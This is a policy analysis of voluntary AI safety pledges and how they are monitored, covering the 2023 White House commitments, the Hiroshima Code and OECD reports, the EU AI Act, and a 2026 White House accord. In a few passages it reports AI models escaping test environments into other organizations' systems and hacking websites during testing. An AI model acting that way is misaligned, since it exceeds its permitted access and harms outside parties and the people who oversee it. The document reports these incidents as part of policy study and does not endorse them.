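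The delay shows that a binding law made over three years can still change before its main duties begin. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, the subject of the White House and Seoul agreements, because the Act covers them under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which had started to apply in August 2025. The Commission's 2021 proposal came out before ChatGPT, and legislators added the general-purpose rules during negotiations. The part of the Act closest to the voluntary agreements therefore took much less time to write than the Act's 38 months.

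The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organization with 46 member states. Together with the EU and 11 other countries, its members negotiated the first international treaty on AI and human rights. The organization adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

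By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, this does not count towards the three member-state ratifications required. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified. The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption.

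The convention would also let each state choose whether to apply its principles to private firms or take "other appropriate measures" instead. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen the other option. More than two years of negotiation therefore did not settle whether the principles would apply directly to AI companies.

### Did speed cause the weakness?

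If slower drafting produced binding rules, quick texts with legal force should be rare, and slow texts should be strong and stable. The first prediction partly holds, because the executive order is the only quick text in the table that imposed legal duties. But the order shows that officials can write binding rules in three months when they already have the power to do so.

The second prediction has less support. The convention took ten times as long as the White House commitments and is not yet in force. The AI Act is strong, but its timetable has changed. These seven instruments are also a small, hand-picked group, so the pattern among them is only suggestive.

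Rules made quickly may also have been easier to undo, because when few people can block a text, few can often block its repeal. Biden could issue his order quickly because he needed nobody else's consent, and his successor could revoke it at once for the same reason. The EU took much longer, partly because the Parliament and the member states had to agree, and they had to agree again to delay the high-risk duties.

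The missing legal force has several better explanations than speed.

The most important obstacle to binding rules in the United States was the lack of a suitable statute. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information, but it did not give him a general power to make companies watermark their content or bring in outside testers. Another six months of talks with companies would not have given him that power. The administration acknowledged the problem in the commitments themselves, where it said that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), published the same month by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicted that binding requirements would take time and that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

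Only Congress could have made the eight commitments compulsory, and in 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Congress passed no such law before Biden left office. Party division can't fully explain this, because Republicans held the presidency and both chambers from January 2025, yet the White House accord of September 2026 was again voluntary. Its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

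The G7 could not make the Hiroshima Code binding because it is a forum for governments and cannot legislate. Its leaders could only "welcome" the Code, which they described as something for organizations to follow while governments worked on "more enduring" rules (G7, 2023). The same governments could have negotiated a treaty, and were already doing so at the Council of Europe. By late 2026, that slower text had no more legal force than the Code. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record, because the G7 countries worked on both texts in the same period. It is imperfect, since the treaty deals with human rights and the Code with the conduct of developers.

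Companies were also free to refuse. Soft law works best when refusing has serious consequences, and *Soft law 2.0* gives examples. Video game publishers created their own age ratings to prevent government intervention, and an insurer or funder can make compliance a condition of coverage or funding. Signing could improve the AI companies' reputations and perhaps lead to milder laws, but they would not have lost any licence or contract by refusing.

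Some signatories did not want outside enforcement. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that IBM, which had signed both the White House and Seoul texts, said after Trump's election in 2024 that it opposed burdensome rules "such as mandatory third-party audits". In the same article, Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America called the White House commitments broad and not "game-changing". If the drafters had spent longer and asked for audits, IBM might well have dropped out.

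Even a fairly specific promise gave governments little power over companies. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

More time might still have produced non-binding changes, such as the precise wording and public reporting that Wang and colleagues recommend, if the companies had agreed to them.

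Critics worry that voluntary pledges take pressure off lawmakers, and there is a little evidence for this. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". But this was a press office's answer, and it doesn't show that the Seoul agreements delayed a law.

The AI Act also supports the critics' argument better than the treaty does. A bill was already under way in Brussels when ChatGPT appeared, and legislators could add binding duties for the new models to it. No such bill was close to passing in Washington. That difference mattered more than how many weeks anyone spent on a voluntary text.

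When lawmaking is slow, the technology may change before the rules apply, which lawyers call the pacing problem. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapts Winston Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". The delay to the AI Act gives this some support. But most of the programmes in Marchant's survey lacked enforcement, and flexibility alone does not make soft law a good substitute for a statute.

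### How a voluntary promise can still bind

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a consumer law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, could apply to a misleading promise. Under the commission's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something important enough to affect what they do.

Suppose a company promises the White House that independent experts will test every major model before release, and tells customers that they do. If it then releases a model that no outsider has tested, its statement to customers is false, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action over that statement even though the original promise was voluntary.

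FTC enforcement has limits. The agency would normally have to show that a company made a misleading claim, and a company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind may not have done so. The claim also has to matter to consumers. A false statement about child safety probably would, but one about guarding model weights against disloyal staff might not. Vague promises are also hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a company lied about "empowering" its safety team. Even if the FTC wins, a first case usually ends in an order to change the practice, and the company is fined only if it breaks that order.

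The FTC collects this kind of evidence. In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, it asked for the company's public statements on what its products could do, its disclosures about their risks, and any research on how consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. The investigation began in 2023 and was still open in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025), so this route can be slow.

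A new FTC investigation became public on 30 September 2026, one day after Trump and the company leaders signed their accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major US regulatory action after reports of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a person familiar with them (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, but the agency declined to say more about the investigation (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives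 (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

No public information ties the FTC's demands to the White House, Hiroshima or Seoul texts. Press reports connect them to recent incidents, including some in which unreleased models hacked websites during testing. Judging by its scope, the request for marketing materials could cover statements about the older pledges if the companies used them to sell their products. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking those pledges. On the same day as the FTC's first demands, a group of state attorneys general took a similar route and sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

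Consumer law of this kind punishes false claims, so a company can lower its risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer public claims about them. A duty to report would prevent companies from choosing silence, but none of the three voluntary texts could create a duty enforceable in court.

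## What companies did about the White House commitments, and what replaced them

No official was responsible for checking whether the White House signatories kept their promises, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. The fullest account is by Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford who scored all 16 companies on what each had published by 31 December 2024. The companies averaged a little over half the available marks.

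### From a promise to a score

Each of the study's 30 indicators is a phrase from the White House text turned into a yes-or-no question. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise. The team read model reports, safety policies and blog posts, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything it had missed. Across 16 companies, the team's two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, which the whole team then settled.

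For example, the fourth commitment, on helping outsiders report flaws, became two indicators. The first is whether the company set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in its AI systems. The second is whether it added AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

- Anthropic scored 2 out of 2. It ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its models and later extended it to attacks that get past a model's safeguards.
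- Adobe scored 1. It opened no new scheme but extended an existing one to Firefly, its image generator.
- Salesforce scored 0. It had a bounty programme and cited it as evidence of compliance, but did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems.

Together, the 16 companies scored 11 of 32 possible points, or 34.4%. Adobe's result looks a little harsh, since a company that has added its AI models to an existing bounty program has little need for a second one.

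### What companies had documented by the end of 2024

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The results varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs that AI made something | 4 | 92% |
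| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Helping outsiders report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues score Palantir differently in their main text and their detailed tables. The main text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17%. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which raises the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. The lower figure better reflects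 what companies had shown they were doing.

The paper gives the overall average as 53.3%, but the company scores in its main text average 52.5%. The difference comes from the same three default points for Palantir and one extra point that Scale AI has in one table but not in another.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect disloyal staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only ones to document tests in every risk area listed in the commitments, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

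The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Each member received two points for sharing information because it belonged to the Forum. A few of the other companies earned those points in other ways, so this scoring rule explains only about 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The members are also mostly the large developers that the commitments were originally meant for.

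The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, at 69.0% against 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers doubt that the earlier start explains the gap. They suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. Six of those seven companies are the Forum's members, so this largely repeats the finding about Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%.

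### How much the scores can prove

Several features of the method distort these results, some upwards and some downwards.

A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since this could help a thief. But each of the three security measures had been documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

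**Some companies got points by default.** Eight of the 16 companies had no models that produced images or audio, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking. Those marks made up 32 of the 256 points that all the companies earned. Palantir got seven of its 14 points by default, four for watermarking and three for model weights. Leaving out all 35 default points, and the questions they belong to, lowers the overall result from 53% to about 50%. It also widens the gap between the Forum's members and the other companies, because most of the default points went to companies outside the Forum. The members stay at 74%, while the others fall from 41% to 34%.

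Watermarking still ranks as the best-kept promise. The eight companies that made image or audio models averaged about 84%, even though Apple scored zero. Most had joined a coalition that develops a common standard for labelling where content comes from.

The researchers ignored news reports and leaks so that each company's score would depend only on what it chose to publish. OpenAI got full marks for testing based on what it published about its o1 model. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. A yes-or-no score based on company documents can't reflect complaints like that, so full marks don't prove that a company tested its models well.

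**The commitments may not have covered the model that was scored.** For indicators about a particular model, the team scored each company's flagship. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model, but the July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Microsoft therefore probably lost at least one point for omitting something from a report it had not promised to write.

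The most important limitation is that the scores can't show whether signing changed anything. The researchers' automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI got both points for the fourth commitment because of a bug bounty it opened in April 2023, three months before the White House announcement. The Frontier Model Forum is more plausibly an effect of signing. The text commits companies to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards, and four of them founded the Forum in the month of the announcement. But the companies helped to write that text, and they may have offered the promise because they were already planning the Forum.

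The study also offers only limited evidence on whether exact promises work better than vague ones. Twelve companies got the point for the vague promise of "advancing AI safety research", while the much more exact promise to detect insider threats had one documented success. But the scoring makes these results hard to compare. The researchers were lenient where the wording was vague, so a company could get credit for research with a single published tool. The security promises were exact, but the measures themselves were secret, so outsiders could not check them. A fair test would need promises that are both exact and open to inspection, and the White House text has few of those.

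### What the companies and their critics said

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked each what it had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies gave evidence of progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and reporting publicly. This mostly matches the later scores, even though those were based on published documents rather than answers to a journalist. The exception is public reporting, which came second in the table above.

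Eight companies also published statements about how they were meeting the commitments, but the researchers did not accept all of them. Meta, for example, cited its public documents about its models as proof that it shared information. The researchers counted those as public reporting and gave points for sharing only when a company passed on information it had not already made public. They preferred a page on Anthropic's website that lists what the company has done about each of its promises. Critics can check the specific claims on such a page, though the page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

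Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His assessment fits the leading developers' average score of 74% better than the overall average of 53%. In his view, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of that ability.

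The two assessments disagree about whether OpenAI extended its bug bounty to problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave the company a point for doing so, while Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded such problems. Even if OpenAI changed its rules after he spoke, that would not explain the point, because Wang and colleagues relied on an OpenAI document from 2023. Since careful readers can disagree on a question this specific, individual scores deserve less trust than the broad pattern.

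Large developers wrote down much of what they had promised to do. They did best where publication also helped them sell a product or where an industry standard was already taking shape, and worst on security and on inviting outsiders to look for faults. This is more than critics who call the pledges empty would expect, but it falls well short of showing that the pledges caused what the companies did.

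### A pledge without an end date

On paper, the commitments still stand, and nobody has formally withdrawn them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says they were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has passed no such national regulations. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not meet the condition, and neither would another voluntary agreement.

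Nobody monitors the White House commitments, and the document is now in the archive of Biden's White House website. When AI safety became a top priority in Washington again in September 2026, the government and the companies wrote a new document.

The immediate cause was a series of accidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay that month calling on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models.

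### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord therefore covers models that companies are already training and selling, not just machines far cleverer than people.

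It describes "four layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
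3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

All six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other 11 companies from 2023, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not part of the accord, so it did not replace the commitments for them.

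| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | 6 companies and the president |
| Wording | Companies "commit" to act and "will" do certain things | Signatories "believe" each company "should" act; they "will" meet regularly |
| Duties | 8 commitments, which researchers split into 30 indicators | 4 layers of control, plus the meetings |
| Subjects | Testing, security, watermarks, public reports, bias, privacy, social benefits | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and the company's controls over them |
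| Checks inside the company | Protections against disloyal staff, but no general audit | An internal team and a board committee |
| Outside checks | Experts test models before release | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Monitoring of the promises | None | None at signing; a government task force later met the companies |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; added on 3 December 2026 |

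The older text is more firmly worded. For example, it commits the companies to watermarking and says they "will also develop tools" to identify content that their systems made. The accord's main sentence only states a belief about what each company should do. Some news coverage made it sound stricter. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the four layers at length, says that the document "mandates" them. A stronger reading has a little support, since Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law. Even so, a company could adopt none of the four layers and still truthfully say it believes in them.

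The companies' only unqualified promise, to keep meeting on safety standards, may matter more than it seems. Competitors who agree on how to develop their products risk breaking competition law, and Amodei had asked the government to waive those rules for work on safety. Connor Martin writes in his Council on Foreign Relations essay that Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation, although he thinks it is unclear whether Trump meant that.

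The accord's four layers also omit the earlier promises of watermarks, bug bounties, specific protection for model weights, research on bias and privacy, and public reports. Some of these were the promises companies had documented least, but public reporting and watermarking were the two best-kept promises of 2023.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments on verification. Under the 2023 commitments, outside experts looked for dangers in a model before its release. Under the accord, an auditor would assess the system that is supposed to catch those dangers, and a board committee that doesn't run the company day to day would receive the results. In terms of bindingness, the accord has weaker obligation than the 2023 text but, at least on paper, more delegation.

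That extra delegation has limits. Each company designs its own controls and picks its own auditor, which is why Wheeler objects that the companies define their own oversight. An internal team also doesn't help much if managers don't listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about its models' cybersecurity months before a damaging hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

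The government announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Duball notes, named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, whose investigation of AI companies became public the next day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start and not "the only thing we will ever do".

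### The deadlines, and a test of the new text

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

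| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a team inside the company that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical controls on safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

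The steps are still voluntary, but they address part of Martin's complaint that nobody could show a company had broken the accord. If a company has no auditor on 1 January 2027, it will have missed a deadline it accepted. The dates were set just 65 days after the signing, whereas the 2023 commitments never had any.

Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from the 2023 text: precision, a good fit with each company, and public verification. These recommendations are a useful test of the new text.

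The original accord is not precise enough. The December dates improve it, because hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap are events that either happen or don't. "Minimum internal standards" is much looser, since the published steps do not define the minimum. A company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting, so it could miss that date without breaking its commitment. Companies must hire auditors by a set date but, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone has examined a model.

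The accord suits its signatories better than the uniform list of 2023 did. Its four layers of control over frontier models make sense for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They fit Nvidia less well, because although it builds its own models, it makes most of its money selling the chips other companies use to train theirs, and the accord has no separate duties for suppliers.

The accord is weakest on public verification. The roadmap is the only one of the five steps that a company must announce. Auditors report to the board, and neither the four layers nor the December steps require a company to publish those reports, or even a summary. Under the researchers' six-month deadline, the signatories would have to report on their progress by the end of March 2027, but no such report is due. Unless companies volunteer the information, future researchers would have to search company websites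 and count a lack of disclosure as failure, as this team did.

Companies signed two other voluntary texts that autumn. In the Paris call of 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation drafted the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI, after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

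## How the Hiroshima Code went from a text to public reports

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Code in October 2023 and promised monitoring tools. The first tool took 466 days (about 15 months), almost three times as long as the governments had spent on the Code.

| Date | Step | Days after the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | G7 ministers commit in Trento to monitoring, with the OECD's help | 137 |
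| 9 July to 6 September 2024 | The OECD tests a draft questionnaire | 253 to 312 |
| 7 February 2025 | The OECD opens the reporting system | 466 |
| 15 April 2025 | First deadline for reports | 533 |
| 28 May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 | 941 |

More than four months passed before Italy chaired the Trento meeting. The work was slower after that, partly because more people took part. Businesses, academics and civil society groups commented on the draft, and 20 organizations in 10 countries tested it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The 20 organizations included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. They asked for fewer repeated questions and clearer terms, and worried about what would happen to confidential information (Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on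 the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*).

When the system opened, 13 companies had pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank (Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). All 13 did so. Twelve of their reports are dated no later than 23 April 2025, eight days after the deadline, and Amazon's is dated 31 October.

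Published totals for the first round differ because reports kept arriving. The OECD released 19 reports in May 2025 and analysed 20 that September. The 25th and last came in at the end of December.

### How reporting works

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions for companies in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about AI systems, governance inside the organization, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Each section corresponded to certain actions in the Code. All but one of the questions allowed free-text answers. Two examples are "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" and "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?"

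OECD staff check only that the organization is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organization attests that its answers are accurate, but nobody verifies this, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

A company that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire can appear on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). This listing gave the Code something like signatories for the first time, but it does not certify that a company complies with the Code. The OECD can remove a company that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report, but the published rules don't assign anyone to look for such cases.

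The OECD's rules require companies to report at least every 12 months and make a lapse of more than a year grounds for removal. In its public announcements, however, the OECD only invites or encourages them to report.

### What a reader can verify in one report

Anthropic's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), answers every question but contains little information itself. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to the Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's website. The answer about insider threats, for example, just names a section to look up there.

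Readers can check some of the report's claims. Anthropic says it publishes test results with each new model, and anyone can look for them in the document for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time. The company also says it tells users they are talking to an AI, which is quick to confirm.

Readers have to take other answers on trust. Anthropic says that all staff learn about its safety policy when they join. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, it answers only "yes", so an outsider can't tell how many reports it received or whether one ever changed a decision.

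The linked pages can also change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that most of the answers cite, now covers how the company complies with SB 53, a California law passed after Anthropic filed the report. Someone who follows a link from April 2025 may therefore find a later policy.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is about 30 pages long, while Anthropic's is about 10. It names outside groups that tested OpenAI's models, including METR and Apollo, so readers can compare OpenAI's account with theirs. Readers can't check its descriptions of internal scorecards and risk reviews this way.

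OpenAI used GPT-4o as an example of its testing. It says more than 100 outside testers examined the model, some with access for several months before release. The Washington Post reported that the same model's internal tests were rushed. These accounts could both be true, since one is about outsiders and the other about staff. But the OECD report includes only the first, and nobody at the OECD had the job of asking about the second.

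### What the OECD learned from the first round

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the submissions for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). They aimed to describe practices across the questionnaire's seven sections, not to judge individual companies.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the results. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical labels, which larger firms were still piloting. (Watermarking had scored highest among the White House promises, but those scores covered a different group of companies and included points given by default.) Companies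 that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Many organizations had contact with universities and governments, but fewer had contact with civil society.

All these findings come from self-reports by companies that chose to take part. The OECD says in its summary that investment in AI safety is growing, but there was no earlier round of reports to compare with. The free-text format also made the answers hard to compare. The news service MLex noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) that the reports varied widely and often cited EU legislation as an influence on companies' AI governance. If companies were partly describing what they did to prepare for the AI Act, the Code deserves less credit for those measures.

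*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside review by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, was more critical. It examined 24 reports and found most answers general and hard to verify. Organizations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well it worked, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some of the companies with the most resources were among the vaguest about how their policies worked in practice.

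The reviewers blamed the questions as well as the companies. Many questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how. About a third of the reports also referred readers back to earlier answers, so the repetition that pilot participants had complained about probably remained.

Bogen and colleagues still thought the system was valuable and wanted to expand it. They disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and that one of the ten authors had since taken a job at Amazon's cloud business.

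### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organizations, 16 of which had filed twice.

| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
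| Amazon | Reported six months late | Pledged, not reported |
| Cohere | Not reported | Reported |
| Mistral AI | Not reported | Pledged, not reported |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported |
| xAI | Not reported | Not reported |

Seven of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments have filed at least one report: the first six in the table and Salesforce. Apple, IBM and Nvidia are among the nine that have not. No Chinese company has filed a report either.

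Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that the eligibility rules excluded organizations from 13 countries whose governments supported the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, home to two of the original Seoul signatories. Other organizations could have taken part but did not. Fewer than half of the 17 that had advised on the design of the reporting system filed a report.

**Most pledges had not yet led to reports.** When version 2.0 launched, the OECD announced that "more than 50" organizations had pledged to use it. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organizations that want to report, gives the number as 57. The OECD (2026) published a list of about 56 names, and 21 of those organizations had reported six months later. Those that had not include Amazon, Mistral, Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando.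 They have not missed a deadline, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and set 1 September 2026 only as the cut-off for its next analysis. Another 14 organizations, including Anthropic, reported without being on the list.

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organizations, or 64%, filed again in 2026. By the end of November, the other nine had gone more than a year without a new report, though ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, had passed the one-year limit by less than two weeks. The others were AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. TELUS Digital's parent company did file. The nine old reports are still on the OECD's list, where a casual reader might mistake them for current ones.

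Some of the companies that filed a second report did so late. OpenAI and Microsoft filed their first reports in April 2025, and the OECD dates their second reports to the third quarter of 2026, at least two months after the 12-month limit.

### A lasting institution or a writing exercise

One reason to call the Code a success is that it has lasted while the G7 presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France. The reporting system opened 18 days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and American companies still used it. OECD staff collect and publish the reports and revise the questions. A supporting group of governments had grown to 57 countries by January 2026, and it adopted a new action plan in Tokyo that March (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*). The White House commitments have firmer wording, but they never had a reporting system, staff to run one or a supporting group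 of governments.

However, filing a report mainly shows that a company is willing to write one. Large developers already publish safety policies and model documents, so a report may take them little more than a few days of linking to these. Companies have also resisted being judged on the results. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that wrote their reports to score well. That worry is reasonable for a voluntary system, but without scores, a company with weak practices risks little by reporting.

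The best evidence of an effect on companies comes from the same researchers' interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many said that preparing the report had been as useful as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what. This is a real but modest benefit, reported by companies that had reason to speak well of the exercise. The published findings include no case of a company holding back a dangerous model or adding a safeguard because of a question from the OECD.

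The Code has lasted well as an institution, but there is little evidence that it changed how companies build AI. Nobody compares companies' answers with what they do, so "monitoring", the G7's word for the system, is too strong. Even after 15 more months, a pilot and wide consultation, the G7 governments did not give anyone the power to check the answers, which suggests that haste was not the main problem here either.

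### Wider participation in version 2.0

The second version of the form combines tick-boxes with written answers. Respondents say whether they develop models, build applications on them or put AI systems to use (the OECD calls this last group deployers). The form marks which questions are relevant to each role. The aim was to make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized firms.

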